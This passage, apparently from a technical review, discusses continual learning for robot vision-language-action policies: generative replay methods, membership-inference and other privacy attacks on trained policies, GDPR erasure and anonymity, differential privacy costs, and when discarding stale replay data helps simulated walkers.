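If the instructions are 40 degrees apart and $\alpha = 0.3$, the network avoids a penalty only when $g$ is at least 12 degrees closer to its own instruction than to the old one. On a sequence of kitchen tasks, this reduced NBT from 20.6 to 8.6 points, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

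Latent replay works only while the encoders stay fixed. If later training changed them, they would produce different features for the same scene, and the stored features would no longer match. The robot therefore can't improve its vision as it learns.

### Generating the old tasks

A robot's owner may never have had the old recordings. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* points out that a policy often arrives as weights, without the demonstrations it was trained on. Generative replay could replace the missing recordings.

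World-action models are well suited to generating replay data because they predict future camera images as well as the robot's actions. Such a model can generate an entire episode by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. R²-WAM does this from the written instruction alone. *RIFAR* also uses a world-action model but starts each episode from a short piece of a real demonstration. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action, and starts it from a single real image.

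Each result below compares generated data with real recordings in the same system:

| Method | Kept from each old task | Simulation: generated / real | Real robot: generated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| R²-WAM | The instruction and 20 generated episodes | 92.7 / 94.6 | 89.5 / 91.8 |
| *RIFAR* | The first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations | 91.0 / 91.8 | 57.8 / 59.8 |
| *Dream to Remember* | The first image of 50 demonstrations | 74.9 / 73.9 | Not compared |

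The rows aren't comparable because they use different measures and tasks. R²-WAM's figures are final success across four LIBERO suites in simulation and a score for partial progress on the real robot. RIFAR's figures are AUC scores, and its simulation tasks come from LIBERO-Goal. The last row gives final success on eight tasks from LIBERO-90.

#### Checking the robot's motion

R²-WAM prepares its replay data just after the robot has learned a task:

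1. The model generates 40 episodes. It produces a starting image from the instruction, then alternates between predicting the next images and the actions that go with them.
2. A vision-language model finds the point where the task is complete, and the program deletes everything after it.
3. A simulator that contains only the robot carries out the generated actions. The program compares this motion with the arm's motion in the generated video.
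4. The program keeps the 20 episodes in which the two motions agree best.

The model needs the second step because it can't detect when a task is finished. For example, it may put a bowl on a plate and then reach down to grasp it again. Final success on LIBERO-Spatial was 76.1% with unedited episodes, 80.8% with only the endings removed, 70.8% with only the motion check, and 94.0% with both. The paper suggests that the aimless motion at the end of uncut episodes makes the motion check unreliable.

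To test the motion check, the researchers generated 400 episodes from real starting images and ran their actions in the full simulator. The actions completed the task in 82.5% of the most consistent fifth of episodes and 41.2% of the least consistent fifth. Some bad episodes pass partly because the check covers only the robot. If the gripper moves as the video shows but would miss the bowl, the episode can still pass.

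The gap between generated and real data was largest on LIBERO's long tasks, at 88.9% against 94.1%, probably because errors have more time to grow. The five real-robot tasks all involved making a sandwich, each with a different filling. Two of the four scored steps, lifting the top slice of bread and covering the sandwich, were the same in every task. A robot that forgot which filling to use could still earn half the points, so the progress score may understate forgetting.

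R²-WAM keeps no real recordings, but it does store the range of the recorded actions for each task, which it uses to rescale them. A person also has to mark the correct ending in one generated episode per task. The method saves no disk space compared with storing 20 real demonstrations, because it keeps 20 generated ones. Producing and checking these took 18 minutes per task on four high-end GPUs, compared with 1.8 hours for training on the new task.

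#### Checking the actions against the images

RIFAR uses an inverse-dynamics model, which looks at two images 16 time steps apart and predicts the actions that led from one to the other. If its predictions $\tilde a^{\text{inv}}$ differ from the generated actions $\tilde a$, the generated video and actions probably don't belong together. The disagreement over 16 actions, each with seven components, is

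$$E = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{h=1}^{16}\frac{\lVert \tilde a^{\text{inv}}_h - \tilde a_h\rVert}{\sqrt{7}}$$

The program converts $E$ into a reliability score between zero and one. An $E$ of 0.5 scores 0.91, and an $E$ of 1 scores 0.11. The program then judges each episode mainly by its worst fifth, since a short error can ruin the whole task. In simulation, the actions succeeded in 44.0% of all generated episodes and 76.9% of those that passed the check.

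The policy first trains for 500 steps on the new task and the most reliable old episodes. The program then finds the old episodes on which the policy's actions have changed most and replays them for the last 300 steps. On LIBERO-Goal, AUC was 69.5 with neither selection method, 87.1 with the reliability check alone and 91.0 with both.

RIFAR keeps 320 time steps per task, equivalent to about two and a half complete demonstrations. Replaying three real demonstrations, which takes roughly the same storage, scored lower than RIFAR, with an AUC of 85.7. Replaying ten gave 90.7, almost the same as RIFAR, and at Zhu and colleagues' average size, ten demonstrations take only 88 MB. RIFAR used eight GPUs for generation and evaluation in addition to the eight that trained the policy, and the extra GPUs are hard to justify just to save so little disk space. RIFAR also wouldn't help an owner who received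 only the weights, because it needs the start of each real demonstration.

On a real robot arm that learned three tasks, RIFAR lost 8.8% of its initial success on old tasks, compared with 2.8% for replay of 50 real demonstrations. The AUC figures in the table are closer because they also include success just after learning, which was almost the same for both.

#### Using imagined scenes without copying the actions

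Tharwat and colleagues freeze the policy and train a small steering network instead. Policies such as π0 turn random noise into movements, so the steering network can change what the robot does by selecting the noise. Forgetting then happens in the steering network, because training it on a new task changes the noise it selects for old ones.

To prevent this, the world model generates scenes from the old tasks, and a penalty keeps the new steering network close to the previous one in those scenes. Both networks output a mean and a spread for each component of the noise. If the spreads are equal, the penalty for one component is

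$$\frac{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With a spread of 1, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.005, and moving it by 1 gives a penalty of 0.5. Like dark experience replay, the method preserves the network's old outputs, but it uses generated scenes instead of stored ones.

The steering network never learns to copy the imagined actions, so errors in them do less harm. To test this, Tharwat and colleagues trained policies to copy either real demonstrations of LIBERO-90 tasks or the world model's versions of the same demonstrations. Policies trained on the real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time and those trained on the imagined ones 19.6%, so the imagined data was a poor source of new skills. But it preserved old skills about as well as stored real episodes did, as the one-point difference in the table is within the margin of error. Applying the penalty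 only to the stored first images gave 36.4%, so the network also needs scenes from later in each task.

Over eight tasks, the method kept about 400 images, while storing complete episodes would have required keeping about 59,000. That count of 400 excludes starting images for the four older LIBERO suites, which the method also rehearses. Generating the scenes took 30 minutes on five GPUs before each eight-hour training stage on one GPU. Separate steering networks for each task reached 91.3%, so sharing one network lowered the score by about 16 points.

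On a real robot arm, the average success rate across three tasks ended 30 percentage points above the original policy's with rehearsal and 15 points above it without rehearsal. Each test included only 20 attempts per task.

### How errors build up over many tasks

Each prediction in a generated episode becomes an input to the next, so small errors grow. In R²-WAM's generated episodes, the positions where the robot released the bowl differed from the real demonstrations much more than the positions where it grasped the bowl.

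Errors can also carry over from one task to the next when a model trains on replay data it generated and then generates the next round. If each round preserved 95% of the useful variety in the previous one, about 60% would remain after ten rounds.

RIFAR generates new episodes for every old task each time the robot learns another, then discards them. It makes 40 attempts per old task. For the six tasks that the robot learned at the start from real data, these are the shares of attempts that finished and passed the reliability check:

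| LIBERO suite | Before the first added task | Before the fourth added task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 92% | 65% |
| Object | 82% | 20% |
| Spatial | 86% | 51% |

By the last stage, only two of the 40 attempts at picking up the tomato sauce passed, so the program duplicated them to fill ten places in the training data. The robot still forgot only about 2% on LIBERO-Object, so its generated data deteriorated well before its skills did. Four added tasks are too few to tell whether the skills would eventually deteriorate too.

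The check may also become less reliable, because RIFAR retrains its inverse-dynamics model at every stage, partly on generated episodes. The model can therefore learn the errors it is supposed to catch. Some of the fall in the table could come from changes in this model as well as from worse episodes.

R²-WAM avoids repeated copying by generating each task's episodes once, right after the robot learns the task from real demonstrations, and keeping them. Errors in those episodes stay in the training data, and success on the first LIBERO-Spatial task still declined slowly as the robot learned more. Tharwat and colleagues freeze the world model, so the generated scenes don't get worse. But each new steering network copies the one before it, and small changes in the robot's behaviour can still add up.

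People cannot reliably catch these errors by watching the generated videos. In R²-WAM, a model trained on new tasks without replay kept 78% of its accuracy at predicting images of old tasks but only 8% of its success at choosing the actions, so it could still generate a convincing video of a task that the robot could no longer do.

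## Does deleting the recordings protect people's privacy?

Deleting a robot's recordings removes the most obvious privacy risk, which is that someone will look at them. But it doesn't remove what the policy learned from them, and an attacker can often tell from the policy alone whether a particular recording was in its training data.

### What a buffer can reveal

A household robot's replay buffer holds camera images, joint readings and instructions. The images can show faces, letters on a table or somebody half dressed. If the recordings have timestamps, they also show when people get up and leave the house. A robot that takes spoken commands may also store voices, and even a written instruction such as "bring Grandma her insulin" reveals a medical condition.

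Images from home robots have already leaked. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label training data, and that workers in Venezuela shared them in private groups on Facebook and Discord. iRobot said it had consent to collect such data, but participants disputed this in MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

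The images leaked because people had to look at them. If iRobot had deleted the images before anyone else received them, this leak could not have happened. Demonstrations for a VLA need less labelling because they already include the correct actions, but in some replay methods a person still views them. In PHASER, for example, a person may mark the stages of each task.

Privacy is part of the case that Römer and colleagues make for CLARE, a rehearsal-free method. But CLARE's adapters and discriminators learned from the old data, so how well it protects privacy depends on what someone can find out from its weights.

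### Can an attacker tell what a robot trained on?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models usually do slightly better on examples they trained on than on similar new ones. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes an early attack by Reza Shokri and colleagues, who trained imitation models with and without a given record, then trained another model to recognise the difference in their outputs.

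Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested three VLAs. They fine-tuned each one with LoRA on half of the demonstrations in a LIBERO suite and kept the other half for comparison. Both halves showed the same tasks, so the attacks had to recognise particular recordings. The models had no replay buffer, so this is a fair test of how much the weights alone reveal.

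Their simplest attack shows the model an image and instruction from a recording and compares its action $\hat a$ with the recorded action $a$. The score is

$$s = -\lVert \hat a - a\rVert_1$$

and a score close to zero suggests that the model trained on that moment. Suppose the recorded hand moved 3.0 cm. A model that had trained on the recording might output 3.1 cm, and one that hadn't might output 3.6 cm. Another attack doesn't need the recorded actions. It checks how smoothly the model's own actions follow one another over the whole recording, since a model may reproduce a familiar demonstration more steadily.

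The figures below give the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, averaged over four suites. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. (Peng and colleagues call this AUC, but it has nothing to do with the area under the success curve.)

| Evidence used | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error at one moment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
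| Action error over a whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness over a whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Action error worked well on all three models, but smoothness was reliable only on OpenVLA. The attacks on whole demonstrations had perfect scores, but each test used only 100 demonstrations from outside the training data. Even with no false alarms among those 100, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

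False alarms matter when most of the candidates were never in the training data. On OpenVLA, the single-moment attack found 70% of training records at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an attacker tested 10,000 images, of which 100 came from the training data, the attack would correctly identify about 70 and wrongly identify about 99.

Stopping the training early offers little protection. On LIBERO-Spatial, the single-moment attack's score against OpenVLA rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 steps. At that point, the robot succeeded 60% of the time. By 3,000 steps the attack score was 0.91, while the success rate levelled off at around 70%.

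Peng and colleagues also tried to reduce the leak by changing how the finished model ran. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them worked but made the robot much worse at its tasks. The best compromise was to switch off random parts of the network during each prediction, which lowered the attack score to 0.72 with a task success rate of 67.2%. Someone who had copied the weights could run the model without this defence.

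These attacks are less serious than a leaked photograph. The attacker must already have the recording, or at least its images and instruction, and must be able to feed them to the model, so watching the robot work isn't enough. A successful attack reveals only that the recording was used in training. That could still expose a patient if the model was trained in one particular clinic, and it could also help a resident prove that a company used recordings without permission.

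Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training data itself. In model inversion, the attacker repeatedly adjusts an input until the model responds as it would to a training example. *Privacy in Deep Learning* shows an image that Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered this way from a face-recognition model. That model gives a score for each known person, and the attacker can adjust the image to try to increase one of those scores. A VLA outputs movements instead, so this method doesn't transfer directly. Peng and colleagues tested only membership inference, so their results don't show that anyone could rebuild a picture of a kitchen from a VLA's weights.

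Generative replay carries a more direct risk of reconstruction, because the generator is designed to produce scenes like the old ones. If it was trained on recordings from a real home, its images might show that home. *Privacy in Deep Learning* also reports that membership inference can work on generative networks. RIFAR and *Dream to Remember* pose a simpler privacy problem because both keep some real images to start their generated episodes.

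### Why repeated updates make the attack easier

A robot that keeps learning produces a series of models, and comparing two versions can reveal more than studying the latest one. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, demonstrate this first with a running average. Suppose a company publishes the average of some measurement after each night, and ten new measurements arrive every night. If the average is 20.0 after nine nights and 20.5 after ten, the tenth night's average must have been

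$$10\times 20.5 - 9\times 20.0 = 25.0$$

An attacker can now look for one person's measurement among ten instead of a hundred. Michel and colleagues prove that, for such averages, the strength of the best attack on the whole series depends on the size of the new batch and on how unusual the record is. Unlike an attack on only the latest average, this attack doesn't get weaker as more data accumulates.

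Training a network is more complicated than averaging, but a similar effect appeared in a small image classifier. An attack that compared the weights before and after an update was the only one tested that still measured a leak as the number of released versions grew. If a household robot trained every night, anyone who saved each version of its network could try the same attack.

CLARE might make this comparison unnecessary. It trains each new adapter on one task's demonstrations and stores it separately, so a single copy of the model shows which weights came from which task. This follows from the design, but someone would still have to measure whether it helps an attacker.

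*Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and Deng, 2026) presents an attack that tries to infer when a record entered a model's training data and when it was removed. The attack sends the same input to every available version of the model and looks for changes in confidence. For example, if a person asks an online service about an illness, recovers, and then has those queries removed, the dates could reveal how long the person was ill. The paper reports strong results on language and image models. A robot could reveal the same kind of history if it learned to fetch medicine from recordings that were later removed.

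Forgetting should make these attacks harder. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites experiments in which image, speech and language models gradually forgot individual examples, which lowered the risk of membership inference. Methods that keep old weights fixed, such as PackNet and CLARE, may therefore preserve some information about people along with the robot's old skills.

The limited evidence suggests that replay may leak slightly less from the weights, even though the robot trains on the same recordings again and again. *Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification* (2026) tested a network that recognises people by how they walk and found that it became slightly less vulnerable as the share of replayed data rose. The result is only a weak guide to robot policies, which do a very different job, but it gives no reason to think that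 rehearsal-free training makes the weights more private.

### Can stored features be traced back to people?

Some replay systems store numerical features instead of images, or remove the labels. *Prototype-Based Continual Learning with Label-free Replay Buffer and Cluster Preservation Loss* (Aghasanli, Li and Angelov, 2025) describes its unlabelled buffer as privacy-preserving. The buffer holds features from DINOv2, a public image encoder. The program groups these features into clusters and keeps the real sample nearest each centre, plus others one, two and three standard deviations from the centre.

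Removing Anna's name from a picture of her doesn't stop people from recognising her, and encoding the picture may not either. Anyone with a copy of the picture can run it through the same encoder and look for a match in the buffer. The features will be identical if the encoder and its settings haven't changed. A different photo of the same room gives a less certain match. Samples far from the centre may be the riskiest, since unusual records were the easiest to detect in Michel and colleagues' analysis.

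CLIP matches pictures with captions, so someone without any photographs could search a latent-replay buffer of its final image features using a description such as "a person asleep in bed".

CLARE stores no features of individual moments, but its discriminators could reveal where the robot has worked, because they rebuild familiar features best. The invented dishwasher discriminator from earlier has a mean error of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If a picture of one kitchen gives an error of 0.31 and a picture of another gives 0.55, their z-scores are 0.2 and 5.0, so the training data is much more likely to have come from the first kitchen. This would identify a place rather than a particular recording. The privacy risk is a prediction from how the router works, not a measured result.

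### When does the law treat a model as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. Its storage-limitation rule lets an organisation keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. This limit is hard to apply to replay, whose purpose could last as long as the robot does. A company would have to explain why it still needs each recording, and the finding that a few recordings can preserve a skill makes a large archive harder to justify.

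The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has one month to respond. The regulation doesn't cover purely household activities, so an owner who keeps recordings at home for private use may be exempt, but a manufacturer that trains on them isn't.

If a trained model is anonymous, these duties don't apply to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national data-protection authorities, explains the test in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Two things must be so unlikely as to be insignificant for every person in the training data:

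- someone extracts personal data directly from the model;
- someone obtains personal data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The answer can therefore depend on who has access. The same weights might need to withstand more attacks if the company published them than if only its employees could use them. The opinion says that regulators should judge each model separately and expect most to need a thorough assessment.

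Deleting the training data doesn't satisfy this test, because the EDPB accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. The EDPB also says that information may relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, which weakens the claim that a buffer of features is anonymous. It lists membership inference among the attacks that companies should test their models against, and adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack.

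Peng and colleagues' results would therefore be evidence against a claim that a VLA fine-tuned in someone's home was anonymous. They wouldn't be conclusive, because LIBERO's simulated scenes contain no real people and a regulator would also ask who could obtain both the model and a matching recording.

If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. The EDPB's 2024 opinion is guidance for regulators, not a court ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a change to the definition of personal data, so anyone relying on the opinion should check the GDPR's current text.

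### One erasure request in two systems

Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot on five tasks in sequence, and the second is wiping the counter. A visiting carer appears in 100 of the 500 demonstrations of that task. She later withdraws her consent and asks the manufacturer to erase her data.

With Zhu and colleagues' buffer settings, the manufacturer has 20 recordings of each task after the robot has learned five tasks. If she appears in four of the counter recordings, it can delete those four at once. It also has to delete any copies held in backups, in a full archive or by contractors, along with features and saved outputs that came from her recordings. Future training will then use none of this data.

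Deleting her recordings doesn't change the current policy, which trained on all 100 of her demonstrations, including the 96 that had already left the buffer. To remove their influence completely, the manufacturer could return to a saved copy from before the counter task and train again on tasks two to five, which would take 20,000 steps at 5,000 steps per task. But retraining would have only 16 counter recordings and 20 for each later task, so the robot might not learn these tasks as well as before. With a full archive, the manufacturer could use the other 400 counter demonstrations. Keeping more recordings therefore makes it easier to remove one person's influence from the weights, but it also increases the damage from a leak.

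With CLARE, the manufacturer would probably have no recordings left to delete. It could instead delete the counter task's adapters and discriminators, along with the record of the discriminators' normal errors. The base model never trained on the carer's demonstrations, so if each task has its own adapters, this removes everything the policy learned from the demonstrations. The manufacturer doesn't need to retrain the policy, but the robot can no longer wipe the counter.

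Sharing those adapters with a later task saves memory but makes a clean deletion less likely. Suppose the robot learned to wipe the table using some of the counter's adapters. Deleting them would damage the table skill too. Any new adapters for the table would also have trained on features that had passed through the counter's adapters, so they could carry an indirect trace of the carer's data.

The manufacturer also can't remove only what an adapter learned from the carer. To restore the counter skill without her data, it needs new demonstrations or the other 400, which it has deleted. The method in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) has a similar limit. It can make an image classifier forget a whole task, after which membership inference does about as well as guessing, but it can't yet remove individual classes within a task.

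Neither deletion affects copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. Someone who compares an old copy with the new one may even be able to work out what the carer asked the manufacturer to remove, as in Fu and colleagues' attack. With CLARE, the difference between the copies would be exactly the deleted parts.

### What differential privacy would cost

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. Michel and colleagues give the standard definition, which requires for every set of possible results $S$ that

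$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The definition also limits membership inference, because an attack's hit rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, negligible $\delta$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no attack could find more than 2.7% of the training records. The attack on OpenVLA found 70%, which would be possible only if $\varepsilon$ were at least 4.2.

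The usual training method limits the length of each example's gradient to some value $C$, then adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With 128 examples, the sum of the gradients is at most $128C$ long. If training changes 100 million LoRA weights and $\sigma = 1$, the noise is about $10{,}000C$ long. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the useful gradients add up. But this takes many examples, and a household may record only 50 demonstrations of a task.

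The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each demonstration is a record and the carer appears in ten of them, her $\varepsilon$ is 10 instead of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that puts practically no limit on an attacker's success. To protect her as a person, the manufacturer would have to treat all her demonstrations as one record and add more noise.

Rehearsal-free learning has a privacy advantage over replay. Each time replay trains on an old recording, it reveals a little more about that recording. In the simplest accounting the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so forty training runs with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each give a total of 4. More careful accounting gives a lower total, and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) mentions earlier work that tracks privacy loss across tasks this way. A rehearsal-free method uses each demonstration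 in only one run, so later runs can't weaken the privacy guarantee for that demonstration. This holds only if everything the method keeps from the old data, including EWC's importance values and CLARE's discriminators, has the same protection.

The noise makes learning worse in both cases. *Differential Privacy Preservation in Robust Continual Learning* (2022) describes this loss as a difficulty on top of catastrophic forgetting. Fu and colleagues also found that differential privacy and two other defences reduced their attack's success but often made the models less useful. Peng and colleagues' five defences for VLAs did not include differential privacy, so their results don't show how much skill a robot would lose from using it.

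### Keeping the recordings at home

A robot can also keep its buffer on its own drive, where the household can delete it. This would have prevented the Roomba images from leaking the way they did. The main drawback is that the household would need a powerful computer to update all the weights of a model like π0.5. Training only a small adapter would take less computing power.

If the robot trains on a server instead, the manufacturer could promise to delete the uploaded recordings after each training run, but the household would have to trust that promise. The robot could blur faces before it stores or uploads an image, since it rarely needs to see them for chores such as wiping a counter, but the room and daily routines could still identify the residents.

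Storing recordings locally also doesn't protect the policy trained on them. If the manufacturer collects the updated weights from each home, an attacker who obtains them can still test whether particular recordings were used in training. An owner who sells the robot would have to erase its learned weights as well as its buffer to prevent the buyer from running the same test.

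## When does replay preserve outdated behaviour?

Replay preserves whatever behaviour is recorded in the buffer, including outdated behaviour. If a family now wants its cleaning fluid on the top shelf, random sampling still draws old demonstrations of putting it under the sink. The harm depends mainly on whether the change lasts and whether it shows up in the robot's input.

### How much should old data count after a physical change?

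Suppose a robot arm's motor has weakened, and a program must estimate how far the arm now moves in response to a command. The program has $n_o$ measurements from before the change and $n_f$ from after it, each with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The old measurements are also wrong by an average of $M$, because they were taken when the motor was stronger. Yang and colleagues calculate how much weight the program should give the old measurements.

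The program averages each set separately, then combines the two averages with weight $\beta$ on the old one and $1-\beta$ on the new one. The old data shifts the result by $\beta M$, and averaging $n$ measurements reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2/n$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$E(\beta) = \beta^2M^2 + \beta^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_o} + (1-\beta)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_f}$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\beta(M^2+\sigma^2/n_o) = (1-\beta)\,\sigma^2/n_f$. Solving for $\beta$ gives the best weight on old data:

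$$\beta^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2+\sigma^2/n_o+\sigma^2/n_f}$$

With 1,000 old measurements, 100 new ones and a noise variance of 1, the best weight is 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91, if the motor hasn't changed and $M$ is therefore zero. This is the old measurements' share of all 1,100. If $M$ is 0.5, the best weight falls to 0.01/0.261, or about 0.04.

Uniform sampling from the full buffer doesn't make this adjustment, so the old data still gets 91% of the weight and the squared error is 0.21. Using only the new measurements gives an error of 0.01, and the best possible mixture gives 0.0096, so the old data barely helps after a change this large.

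For smaller changes, the program has to weigh the error in the old data against the noise in a small sample. Suppose it keeps only the newest $w$ of $N$ measurements. If a fraction $\rho$ of the full buffer is stale, and a fraction $\rho_w$ of the newest $w$, discarding the rest helps once $M$ exceeds

$$M^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w-1/N}{\rho^2-\rho_w^2}}$$

In the example, keeping only the 100 new measurements helps if $M$ is above 0.10. With only ten new measurements, $M$ would have to be above 0.32. Slightly wrong data can therefore help just after a change and become harmful as new data accumulates.

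This calculation estimates a single number, whereas a robot's network estimates many quantities that affect one another. The data the robot collects also changes as its policy changes. Yang and colleagues use the formula only to explain why a trade-off should exist, and they measured it in simulation.

### What simulated walkers gained and lost by forgetting

Their main test used a simulated two-legged walker and the learning program DreamerV3, which builds a world model from its replay buffer and trains the policy largely on experience that the model generates. One version kept the full history, up to a million moments, and another kept only the newest 10,000, or about twenty episodes. Each pair of runs started from the same partly trained walker. The physics changed after 40,000 frames, and the table gives average returns over the next 90,000 frames, with standard errors across five seeds.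 The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse history | Full history, weighted by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors fall to half strength permanently | 177 ± 21 | 323 ± 30 | 387 ± 27 | 163 ± 13 |
| One motor fails permanently | 232 ± 40 | 404 ± 34 | 418 ± 28 | 246 ± 48 |
| Motors alternate between half and full strength | 481 ± 17 | 290 ± 19 | 484 ± 24 | 464 ± 11 |
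| No change | 936 ± 3 | 735 ± 27 | 816 ± 22 | 936 ± 4 |

Recent data gave better results after both permanent changes. It did much worse when the motors kept returning to full strength, because the old data then became correct again. It also scored 201 points lower when nothing changed, so a buffer that always discards old data handles occasional large changes better but performs worse in ordinary conditions.

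When changes recurred, the recent-data version scored 191 points less than keeping everything. It lost by about as much when nothing changed, so much of the loss may come from having too little data of any kind. Yang and colleagues also tried clearing the buffer once, at the first change, and letting it grow again. When the motors kept recovering, this still scored 175 points less than keeping everything. They take this as evidence that losing data from returning conditions itself lowers the score, but they don't report how clearing the buffer once would affect the score if the motors never changed.

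Clearing the buffer once after a permanent change worked well, but the program has to know when the change happened. In a separate set of runs at half strength, clearing the buffer scored 425, compared with 288 for keeping the newest 10,000 moments and 220 for keeping the full history. A random sample of 10,000 moments from the full history scored only 128, so the advantage of the recent data didn't come from using a smaller buffer.

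The "diverse history" column shows WMAR, a method that keeps a broad range of past experience. It roughly matched or beat the better of the two simpler buffers in all three conditions with a change, but lost 120 points when nothing changed. On a second simulated robot, a running "cheetah", it scored between the two simpler buffers after a motor failed, beating the full history by 111 points but trailing recent data by 184. It also scored between them with recurring changes, when it trailed the full history by 42 points and recent data trailed by 126.

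#### How large and how lasting the change must be

Forgetting old data wasn't worthwhile when the permanent change was small. The recent-data version still scored lower when the motors kept 90%, 70% or 60% of their strength. It trailed by 154 points at 60% but led by 68 at 50% in the same set of runs, so the threshold for this walker and this window lies between a 40% and a 50% loss of strength. The threshold might be lower for a program that clears its buffer only once, because it wouldn't have to train on so little data before the change.

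Age is a good guide to staleness only if old conditions do not return. Yang and colleagues measure this with the probability that a randomly chosen stale moment is older than a randomly chosen current one. It is 1 after a permanent change and close to 0.5 when conditions alternate often, so that age is little better than chance at identifying stale moments. As they made the old conditions return more often, this probability fell from 1.00 to 0.53, and the recent-data version went from leading by 146 points to trailing by 287. The two versions were about equal at 0.87. Doubling the window to 20,000 moments reduced the losses.

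Forgetting consistently lowered scores across settings when changes recurred. With another learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, the recent-data version trailed the full-history version by 123 points. In an outside benchmark where the stiffness of the walker's joints varied in cycles, it trailed by 222. Forgetting helped less reliably after permanent changes. After a motor failure, TD-MPC2 gained only 8 points from forgetting, with a standard error of 15. It already scored near 800 with its full history, which left little room for improvement.

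### Can a robot tell when to discard its old data?

A simulator's designers know when they have changed the physics, but a robot has to infer it. Yang and colleagues estimate how strongly each joint responds to its motor from the commands $a_t$ and the joint speeds $v_t$ during an episode:

$$K = \frac{\sum_t (v_{t+1}-v_t)\,a_t}{\sum_t a_t^2}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If $K$ falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the motor seems to have lost half its strength. The selector checks for sudden shifts in $K$ and labels the earlier episodes stale if they differ enough from the latest ones. It recommends discarding old data only if the estimated loss of strength is at least 40% and the estimated probability that stale moments are older is at least 0.87.

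In all five runs at half strength, the program detected the permanent change one episode after it happened, but it recommended the better buffer in only three. In one of the failures, its estimate of the lost strength, 36%, was too low. In the other, it estimated the loss accurately enough but misjudged which older episodes were stale.

The selector chose the better buffer for 19 of 24 saved training histories, but a rule of never discarding anything could have scored nearly as well. Forgetting was better in all five runs at half strength, and the averages suggest that keeping everything was better in most of the other 19. The selector also examined each history after the run was over, and its thresholds came from the same simulated walker, so it has not yet made a decision on a working robot.

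In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let a real model car make a similar decision while driving. The car compares its world model's predictions with what happens. If the prediction error for observations or reward moves more than three standard deviations from normal, the car starts training again and leaves out of the buffer all data from before the change, since it may reflect different physics.

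To test this, they put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car began to slip and sometimes spin out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. It then learned to drive slightly slower. The average prediction error hardly changed, because the program averages over many measurements and the main error was in how fast the car turned. The drop in reward was a much clearer signal, but a household robot that learns only from demonstrations wouldn't have that signal.

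The experiment shows that a real vehicle can adapt without its old data, but not that discarding the data helped, because the results include no run that kept it. If someone removed the socks, the car would have to relearn fast driving with a buffer full of data from slippery corners.

### Why changing the buffer's size isn't enough

Some changes make only part of the old data false. For example, a robot might have a fast charging dock in the hall and a slower one in the kitchen. If a fault makes the hall dock slower than the kitchen one, the robot's old records of the hall dock are wrong, but its records of the kitchen dock are still right. The robot should now go to the kitchen, even if it has visited only the hall since the fault.

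The Local Change Adaptation tests reproduce this problem. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used a simulated arm with two targets:

1. The arm trains from starting positions everywhere. Reaching the first target earns a reward of 4, and reaching the second earns 2.
2. The reward at the first target drops to 1. The arm now trains only in a zone around that target, which it can't leave.
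3. The experimenters test the arm from starting positions everywhere. From most of them, it should now go to the second target.

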